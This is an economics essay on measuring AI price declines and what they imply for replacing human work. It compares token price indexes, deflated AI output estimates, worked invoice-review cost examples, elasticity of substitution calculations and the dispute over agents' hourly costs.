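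Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits, or losses. Nils H. Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors have been covering AI companies' losses. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects by analyzing open-weight models separately. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On the science questions, the cost of these models fell 4.6-fold a year, almost as fast as for all models. In mathematics it fell 4.7-fold, compared with 11.7-fold for all models, so lower profit margins may explain much more of the fall there. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

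By contrast, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times as much as before. A company that needs only last year's performance can therefore expect its bill to fall quickly, but its bill may rise if it keeps upgrading to the best model.

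### Why the rates differ

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes an index that is closer to Zhu's. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, reported that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80% in two years. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives a newer figure for language models, a fall of nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or about half each year. The OECD's *AIKoD data* describes the method, which averages each model's price over all the cloud companies that offer it and adjusts for the hidden reasoning tokens that users pay for with some models.

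| Source | What the estimate prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from models that stay on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu, main hedonic index | Tokens at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| OECD | Tokens at constant quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | About 50% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark answers at a given score, from the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80% to 90% |
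| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest benchmark answers at a given score | About three years to 2026 | 92% |

Part of the difference comes from whether a series tracks all models or only the cheapest. Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens, and a new model that is just as good costs $1. A matched-model index does not change, while the lowest price for that level of capability falls by 90%. A hedonic regression that gives all eleven models equal weight shows a fall of 19%, because only one of the eleven costs a tenth of the old price.

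All three figures describe the same market correctly. A company saves 90% if it moves all its work to the new model and nothing if it stays with its old one. Calculating the average saving requires knowing how much each model sells. Zhu had usage records for only 56 models in 2025, from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to different models. For that group, a simpler hedonic index fell by 86% a year with equal weights and by 95% when weighted by usage. Those rates are close to the ones for fixed scores, but the group is too small and unusual to show how weighting would change the full index.

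The measured rate of price decline also depends on the chosen level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold per year in the lowest. A study that tracks the price of reaching scores that only the latest models can achieve will therefore find faster declines than one that covers the whole market.

These differences may not explain the whole gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell by only 37% a year, and by 57% among models in the top quarter. These are prices per token, so they leave out any saving from models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer. Finding out how much each difference matters would require calculating all the rates from the same models and months.

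### Deflating AI spending

Economists use price indexes to estimate growth in output from growth in spending. If spending on bread rises by 10% and the price of bread also rises by 10%, people are buying the same amount of bread. If the price falls, output grows faster than spending. For AI, the choice of price index can affect estimated output growth more than the growth in spending does.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew 142%, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. They had little data on how this computing was used, so they assumed that half went to running models for users and half to training and research.

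For the half that serves users, Korinek and McKelvey sorted the models on OpenRouter by performance level and tracked the lowest token price at each level, which fell 35-fold a year. They lowered this figure to 16-fold because models' answers to benchmark questions were also getting about 2.2 times longer each year. If spending grows 2.4-fold while the price falls 16-fold, output grows about 39-fold.

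The following table applies other price series to the same growth in spending. The periods don't match exactly, so the results only show how sensitive the answer is to the choice of price series.

| Price series | Growth in AI output for users, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 160% |
| Zhu, main hedonic index | 300% |
| OECD | 400% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 1,200% |
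| Roodman and Bye | 3,000% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 3,750% |

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine that all AI computing takes place on an island, which sells AI services to the rest of the economy and buys electricity and labor from it. The island's GDP is the value of the services it sells and the models it trains, minus what it buys. This GDP grew by about 145% in 2025, to $251 billion. Adjusted for quality, it grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025.

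In 2023 prices, AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025. The $31 trillion is roughly what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. As with the million translated emails, nobody would have bought nearly that much at those prices. The figure can't measure how much AI contributed to people's lives, because the entire US economy produced only about $28 trillion in 2023.

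Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this gap between benchmark performance and economic value, noting that people often use a powerful model for a simple task, where a higher benchmark score is worth little. As an upper bound, they calculate that US economic growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI quality had carried over fully into final products. They also measure spending by the cost of computing but deflate it by the prices customers pay, which works only if AI companies' profit margins stay about the same.

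National statisticians also have trouble recording who uses AI. National accounts treat a company's purchase of a computer as investment, but its payments for a model through an API as a running cost. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the API customer is in effect renting capital, so official figures overstate how concentrated AI is among the companies that produce it. They estimate that AI made up 17% of the world software market in 2025. As that share grows, errors in the price index for AI will affect measured investment and productivity more.

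### From benchmark questions to usable results

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the first version's result. The new estimates range from an annual fall of 0.58 in logs to an annual rise of 0.79, depending on the method and period, and every interval includes zero.

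The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, so about two thirds of the observations use a count made later. If a developer changed a model in the spring so that it needed half as many tokens, the data would not show it. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict the 13-fold fall.

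The price of a task could well be rising for some buyers. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may rise even as tokens get cheaper, because agents use so many.

Even better token counts would not give the full cost of a usable result, because a buyer has no answer key and must also pay to have answers checked. Suppose an expert can check a GPQA Diamond answer in one minute, which costs $1. An answer and its check would then cost $1.30 with the early 2025 model and $1.00 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The buyer would save only 23%, even though the model's price fell 725-fold.

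In the invoice example, tracking only the price of achieving last year's score can be misleading. The old model cost $2 a run and got 70% of batches right, for a full cost of $36.20 a batch. The small new model succeeds just as often for $0.20 a run, which lowers the full cost by 5%, to $34.40. If the large model costs $6 a run and gets 90% of batches right, the full cost is $25.40, 30% less than with the old model, even though the AI bill has tripled. A company that looked only at the price of last year's score would choose the small model and give up most of the saving.

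Bontadini and colleagues suggest, but leave for future work, an index for agents that would divide the price of a completed task by a measure of how many real tasks an agent can finish without help. Some sellers already charge per completed task. Salesforce, for example, has charged a fixed price per completed conversation for its customer service agent. The index would need a good definition of "completed", since a customer who has to call again about the same problem could be counted as two completed tasks when only one problem was solved.

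A company can build its own simple index. It could keep 50 past invoice batches with known correct results and run them every quarter with the agent it would use at the time. Each time, it would record the AI bill, the minutes spent on review and repair, and the errors that reviewers missed. Because the batches stay the same, the company can switch the index to a new model without assuming that the difference in price reflects a difference in quality.

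The company should also test some new batches each quarter, because its staff may have adjusted the agent's instructions to suit the old ones, which would make the agent do better on them than on new work. It should update the human cost too, because wages change and workers may start using AI. If the AI cost falls from $36.20 to $25.40 over a year while the human cost rises from $70 to $72, the adjusted cost ratio falls from 52% to 35%.

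## From relative cost to forecasts of substitution

When the adjusted cost ratio falls below one, AI produces a usable result for less than a person does. Employers may not switch to AI at that point, although forecasts of substitution often assume they will. The ratio compares the cost of single results, while a company usually pays people by the month to do many different tasks. The company may therefore keep a worker when AI costs half as much per result, then let the worker go a year later when the ratio has hardly changed.

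### Why a cheaper batch may not replace a worker

In the invoice example, a batch costs $36.20 with AI and $70 with a worker, so the company saves $33.80 per batch by using AI. If setting up the agent costs $3,000, the company earns that back after 89 batches. If its accounting software is so old that set-up costs $30,000, it needs 888 batches. A company with 100 batches a month recovers the $30,000 in nine months, while one with ten a month takes more than seven years, even though both have the same cost ratio.

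Expected progress can also delay a purchase. Suppose a company with 50 batches a month would have to pay the $30,000 set-up cost now but expects next year's systems to need only $3,000 of set-up. If it waits a year, it gives up $20,280 in savings but avoids $27,000 in set-up costs, so it should wait, even though buying now would pay for itself within 18 months.

Then there is the rest of the worker's job. Suppose the worker is employed for 160 hours a month, spends 100 of them on 100 batches, and spends the other 60 phoning suppliers and answering questions from colleagues. If the company gives the batches to AI, people still spend 20 hours on review and 27 on rework. That frees 53 hours, or a third of a job. If the company keeps paying the full salary and has nothing else for the worker to do, it saves $200 a month instead of $3,380. (It pays $200 for AI runs, and escaped errors fall from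 five a month to three, which saves $400.)

A department with three such workers frees 159 hours and could manage with two, if they can take over the third worker's phone calls. Large employers can therefore use saved hours to reduce payroll sooner than small ones can.

### A study of 420 visual tasks

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) includes fixed costs and company size in a model of computer vision, AI that interprets images. It builds on *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024), which identified the visual tasks in a US government database of occupations and estimated the cost of systems that could do them. In the newer model, an employer also chooses how accurate a system to buy and can choose to automate only part of a task.

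In simplified form, a task costs the employer

[(1 − δ) + δ·(1 − r)]·W + K

W is the cost of having people do the whole task, δ is the share of the work that is visual, and r is the share of the visual work that AI takes over. K is the cost of a system accurate enough to take over that share, and it rises steeply as r approaches 1.

Suppose a task is 80% visual. A system that takes over 80% of the visual work costs $20,000 a year, and one that takes over all of it costs $60,000. The cheapest choice depends only on how much of the task the employer needs done.

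| Yearly labor cost without AI | With the $20,000 system | With the $60,000 system | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $25,400 | $63,000 | No AI |
| $100,000 | $56,000 | $80,000 | Partial automation |
| $1,000,000 | $380,000 | $260,000 | Full automation of the visual work |

To find out how steeply the cost rises, Li and colleagues trained an image model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. For a task with two categories, a small system replaced 80% of the labor. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the size replaced 91%. With 500 categories, the same upgrade raised the share from 35% to 75%.

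These shares depend on Li and colleagues' assumption that the time a person needs for a decision is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. If a part could have any of four equally likely defects and the AI narrows them to two, it has removed half the uncertainty and so would save half the time. Experiments on reaction times in the 1950s support this assumption for simple choices, but it is less convincing for professional work. A radiologist choosing between two diagnoses may study the X-ray as long as one choosing among four, and an invoice reviewer has to open the contracts no matter how likely the batch is to be right.

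The required accuracy comes from a survey of 3,778 people in late 2023. The respondents, whom Li and colleagues call domain experts, were members of an online survey panel with at least two years' work experience, and each picked an occupation they knew. They estimated how often employees get a task wrong. In the model, an AI system that fully replaces people must be equally accurate. GPT-4o estimated how complex and how visual each task is, and five researchers checked its answers.

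If every firm has to develop its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. Most firms are small, so over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, and the 10.8% comes from the few large ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, and not just a stage on the way to full automation. In their results, this holds mainly when each firm pays for its own system. If all firms in a narrowly defined industry share one system, the proportion of pay worth automating rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares one, it rises to 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of that.

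Today's office agents fall somewhere between these cases. Thousands of companies share the same few language models, so none has to pay to train its own. But each company still has to connect the agent to its own files, write instructions and find out where the agent fails, and it can't share those costs with other companies. Neither 11% nor 99.6% is a forecast for office work. The firm-level figure may also be out of date even for vision, if current general models can do many vision tasks without special training.

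Even if one system served the whole economy, the work worth automating would account for less than 4% of all US pay, because visual tasks are a small part of most jobs. The most affected occupation is airport security screening, where AI could take over 24% of working time if firms in the same industry shared systems. An airport might then need three screeners instead of four, as long as the three could cover the remaining tasks.

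Automating part of a job may change what the remaining work pays. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whom Li and colleagues cite, argue that the effect depends on which tasks AI automates. If it automates the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so wages rise but some workers lose their jobs. If it automates the expert tasks, wages fall and employment grows. A forecast that holds wages constant leaves out both effects.

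### Price and reliability in the invoice example

A falling AI price saves the company in the invoice example little money. The next table gives the cost and human time per batch, starting with the original figures. The second row uses the 13-fold yearly price decline that Epoch AI reports for a fixed level of performance.

| | Cost of an AI run | Batches right | Review | Cost per batch | Human time per batch |
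|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | 70% | Yes | $36.20 | 28 minutes |
| 13-fold price fall | $0.15 | 70% | Yes | $34.35 | 28 minutes |
| Better model | $2.00 | 90% | Yes | $21.40 | 17 minutes |
| Better still | $2.00 | 95% | No | $12.00 | None |

The price fall lowers the total by 5% and saves nobody a minute of work. Raising the success rate from 70% to 90% lowers the total by 41% at the old price. At 95%, the error rate is below the 9.5% limit at which a 12-minute review stops paying for itself, so the company drops the review. Five batches in a hundred then contain an error, the same as when the worker does them. (The last column leaves out the time spent on escaped errors, which is part of the $200 that each one costs.)

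At the limit, where 90.5% of batches are right, a batch costs $21.05 with or without review, but human time drops from 17 minutes to zero. Someone who tracked only the cost ratio would see a smooth decline and miss this sudden drop in hours, which had been shrinking slowly until then.

Improvements in accuracy beyond the limit are also worth more. Each extra percentage point saves $2 a batch without review, compared with 74 cents with it. METR (2026) points out that five extra percentage points of reliability can be worth far more near the top of the scale than near the middle. For the invoices, raising accuracy from 95% to 100% saves $10 a batch, while raising it from 40% to 45% saves $3.70.

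A real company would probably make the change more gradually. The error rate falls to the limit sooner on simple batches than on complicated ones, and reviewers can shorten their checks before they stop. Managers also need evidence that the error rate is under the limit. If 5% of batches are wrong, the company has to check about 130 to be 95% sure. If an error could let through a $50,000 fraudulent invoice, the limit falls to about 2%, so a model that gets 95% of batches right still needs a reviewer.

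The lag could nevertheless mislead forecasters. If years of falling AI prices left employment in accounts departments almost unchanged, they might naturally conclude that AI doesn't replace accounts staff. A few more points of reliability could then reduce employment there, even though the lower prices had not.

### Estimating substitution from prices and spending

Economists measure how readily buyers switch with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads buyers to use about 2% more AI for each hour of labor. They pay 1% less for each unit of that AI, so AI spending relative to labor spending rises by about 1%. If the elasticity is constant, wages stay the same and nothing else changes, an economist can therefore calculate it as

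elasticity = 1 + (log change in AI spending relative to labor spending) / (log fall in the AI price)

Suppose AI spending relative to labor spending rises by 65% in a year (0.5 in logs). The implied degree of substitution depends heavily on the price series.

| Price series | Log fall in price per year | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 0.07 | 8.1 |
| Zhu, main hedonic index | 0.51 | 2.0 |
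| Epoch AI, 13-fold fall | 2.56 | 1.2 |

An economist who misses most of the fall in AI's price will greatly overestimate how strongly buyers respond to price, and one who overstates the fall will underestimate their response. But as long as the price fell, this error can't change whether the estimated elasticity is above or below 1. An elasticity above 1 means that AI's share of spending rose as its price fell, and economists can measure that share without a price index.

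The bias does no harm if the estimate and the forecast use the same series. With an elasticity of 2.0 and another fall of 0.51, AI spending relative to labor grows by 65% again. An elasticity of 1.2 and another 13-fold fall give the same result. Mixing the two series distorts the forecast. Applying the elasticity of 2.0 from a study that used the hedonic index to a 13-fold price fall makes relative spending grow about 12-fold in a year. Applying the elasticity of 1.2 to a fall of 0.51 gives growth of only 10%.

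The condition that nothing else changes is the hardest to meet. If half the growth in spending comes from companies that have only just learned of a product, price explains only 0.25 of the 0.5 growth, and the elasticity with the hedonic index drops from 2.0 to 1.5. Late buyers of generic drugs caused the same problem.

Wages pose a different problem because they affect the cost of both human and AI work. Suppose the cost of an hour of work in the invoice example falls from $60 to $30. The human cost of a batch falls from $70 to $40, but review and rework also become cheaper, so the AI cost falls from $36.20 to $22.10. The ratio of AI cost to human cost rises only from 52% to 55%. If the company no longer reviews its batches, the same wage cut raises the ratio from 17% to 30%. Accepting lower pay would protect workers somewhat more without review, although the AI would still be much cheaper.

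All of these series also measure the wrong price for a buyer who cares about usable results. Suppose companies respond to the full cost of a batch with an elasticity of 4, which is high. A 13-fold fall in the AI price lowers the full cost by only 5%, so the ratio of AI batches to human ones rises by 23%. An economist who compares that 23% with the 13-fold price fall will estimate an elasticity below 0.1 and conclude that companies hardly ever replace workers with AI. If the success rate then rises from 70% to 95% while the AI price stays the same, the full cost falls from $36.20 to $12, and the same companies increase the ratio more than 80-fold.

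### The Cleveland Fed's estimate

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate how easily AI can replace a combination of equipment and college-educated workers in the US economy as a whole. They divide the inputs to production into buildings, equipment, AI and two kinds of labor. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, with a range of 0.76 to 0.95 when they repeat the estimate on resampled data.

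In their terms, an elasticity below 1 makes AI a complement, which means its share of spending falls when it gets cheaper. In their model, halving the price of AI increases the stock of AI capital by 89%, so the stock's total value drops by about 5%. Output rises by 1%, and graduates' wages rise slightly compared with those of other workers.

This doesn't contradict the values of 2.0 and 1.2 above, which in any case came from an invented spending figure. Those values apply to AI services that compete with labor, whereas the 0.89 applies to computer hardware used alongside a mixture of skilled people and machines. A company could replace everyone who reconciles invoices and hire more analysts to use the results. AI would then be a substitute for one kind of skilled work and a complement to skilled work as a whole.

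The price series differs too. Luduvice and Pinheiro ran a hedonic regression on AI chips, using speed, memory and power consumption, and found that quality-adjusted prices fell 27% a year from 2013 to 2024. A chip index covers only the hardware, so if a new model does the same work with a tenth of the computing, the user pays much less but the index doesn't change. Because the data on AI chips were so recent, Luduvice and Pinheiro also used official figures for all computers and peripherals to represent AI in their estimate, although most of those machines ran ordinary software.

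The statistical evidence that the elasticity is below 1 also has a weakness. All 1,500 resampled estimates were below 1, but the search for each one started below 1 and didn't directly explore values above it. When Luduvice and Pinheiro shuffled blocks of years out of order, most of the estimates ended up at a limit they had set in advance. However, a separate check did cover values above 1, and those values fit the data worse.

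In a second experiment, which resembles an AI boom more closely, Luduvice and Pinheiro double the weight of AI in production while keeping its price constant, as if companies had decided to use it much more widely. Output falls by 1.9% because the economy suddenly depends on an input it has little of. But companies in the model don't choose this change, and real ones would be unlikely to adopt a technology that made them less productive. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of managers ordering everyone to use AI than about the effects of AI becoming more useful.

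Employment data are also inconclusive. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite one study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. They cite another in which French firms that adopted AI increased their total employment. Both findings can be true if AI replaces beginners in some tasks but also helps the firms that adopt it grow.

### The dispute over agents' hourly cost

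Forecasts often start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has been growing exponentially, and extending the trend gives a projected year in which AI will do a week's or a month's work. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) points out that this projection leaves out what the work costs. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents will be able to do long tasks well before anyone can afford to use them that way.

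Ord divided the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the length of the horizon. If an agent spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, however long the agent takes. Ord took the figures from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against its budget. Increasing the budget lengthens the horizon a lot at first, but then the curve flattens. Ord calls the budget with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. The saturation point is at a higher budget, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

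At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the end of their curves. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expected practical use to fall further behind METR's trend.

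Ord cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of the most expensive ones, from OpenAI, using an older model's costs. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. The analysis compared hourly cost with the horizon rather than release dates, so it did not directly measure a trend over time.

A 2026 reply uses METR's records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. For each model, it takes the tasks near the model's horizon that the model solved, and divides the token cost by the human cost. This ratio is about 3% for recent models, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. On tasks of one to two hours, GPT-5's successful runs cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10.

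The two differ because Ord's figure uses a spending limit, and most runs stop well below it. Suppose an agent solves one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $10 each. To count the long successes, METR must allow $10 a task, and those successes raise the estimated horizon to, say, 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides $10 by 1.6 and gets $6.25 an hour. The agent spent $1 an hour on the short tasks and $2.50 an hour on the long ones.

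The reply has the better method for average spending. It also includes a useful second test, which caps spending on each task at one thirty-second of the human cost. The horizon is shorter under this cap but still doubles about every three months, so the trend does not depend on large budgets.

The 3% is still too low as a cost per success, because it counts only successful runs, and a model may succeed mainly on the tasks that happen to be cheap. At the horizon half the attempts fail. If failures cost as much as successes, the figure doubles to 6%. (Some earlier reasoning models spent much more on their failures.)

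Neither side includes the cost of review, which changes the comparison far more. Take a two-hour task that costs $240 with an engineer at $120 an hour. At 3%, an AI attempt costs $7.20. If someone needs 20 minutes to check the result, that adds $40, and if the engineer still has to do the task half the time, that adds an average of $120. The total is $167.20, or 70% of the human cost. If Ord's figure of $120 an hour for GPT-5 were right, the total would be $400, and the company would be better off not using the agent. The dispute matters a great deal, but even if 3% is right, AI work is not thirty times cheaper.

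Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a different objection. Even if Ord's figures are right, they describe models that were among the best available when they came out, and the cost of matching an older model falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Even at GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost had fallen by about two thirds in eight months.

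Gundlach and colleagues found in the same data that the best performance was getting more expensive while any fixed level of performance was getting cheaper. This implies a delay between the time AI can first do a task and the time it can do it as cheaply as a person. If the AI cost falls sevenfold a year, the delay is 1.2 years for a task that initially costs ten times as much with AI as with a person, and 2.4 years for one that costs a hundred times as much. The delay grows over time only if each new ability starts out more expensive, relative to people, than the last. Ord expected this pattern, but there is no sign of it in the records of individual runs.

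Epoch AI also cautions that developers make models cheaper partly by training small ones to imitate large ones, and that the small ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. It adds that models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, and that prices could stop falling if demand for agents outgrew the supply of computers to run them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year.

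METR (2026) tried a measure that counts more of the costs, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI at improving something. METR tested it on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, counting both their own running costs and the computing for their experiments. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

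This kind of work has no single cost ratio. Suppose an agent finds improvements worth 1.3% for $500, then finds nothing more however much is spent on it. People would need $3,250 for the same gain, so the agent is 6.5 times cheaper up to that point. With $10,000, people alone achieve 4%. If the company spends $500 on the agent and the rest on people, it gets 5.1%, provided the agent hasn't just used up the easiest ideas. The agent then adds to the human work without replacing it. METR did not measure such combinations, and its earlier research found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

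### What cost ratios miss in AI's favor

Some omissions, such as speed, make substitution look less likely than it is. If all 100 invoice batches arrive on the last day of the month and the company wants to close its books within two working days, it needs seven people on those days without agents. Agents can process every batch overnight. At the original success rate, that leaves 47 hours of review and rework, which three people can finish in time. The cost per batch is unchanged, but a company that used to employ people just for the busy days may save more than the ratio suggests.

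Few companies measure human errors, and people may be reluctant to admit how common they are. If the worker gets 15% of batches wrong instead of 5%, the human cost rises from $70 to $90. The AI cost also rises, because the worker makes mistakes when redoing rejected batches, but the cost ratio still falls from 56% to 49%. Similarly, if human errors were underreported in the computer-vision study, Li and colleagues would have required more accuracy from AI than employers get from their staff, and too few tasks would appear worth automating.

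Li and colleagues also leave out the benefits of AI that is more accurate than people. They argue that this shouldn't change the timing much, because accuracy is so expensive that a system as good as a person will become worthwhile before a better one does. That makes sense when a firm pays for each improvement itself, but less so when a developer improves one general model for millions of customers. A single update can then take the model from worse than a company's staff to better.

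Suppose the agent gets 99% of the invoice batches right without review. Each batch then costs $4 on average: $2 to run the agent and $2 in damage from errors. The worker's errors alone cost $10 a batch, so the company would prefer the agent even to a worker who charged nothing.

Cheaper work also creates new demand. A company that expects to recover only $25 in overcharges from a batch of small invoices would not pay $70 to reconcile it, but will pay $21.40. AI spending rises, but nobody loses work, because no one was reconciling those batches before. The elasticity formula would wrongly count this as substitution.

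New demand can increase human work for a while. When 90% of batches are right, each one still takes 17 minutes of review and rework, compared with an hour before AI. If the lower cost leads the company to reconcile more than about three and a half times as many batches, its staff will spend more hours on invoices than before. When 95% are right, the company drops the review, and no increase in the number of batches restores those hours.
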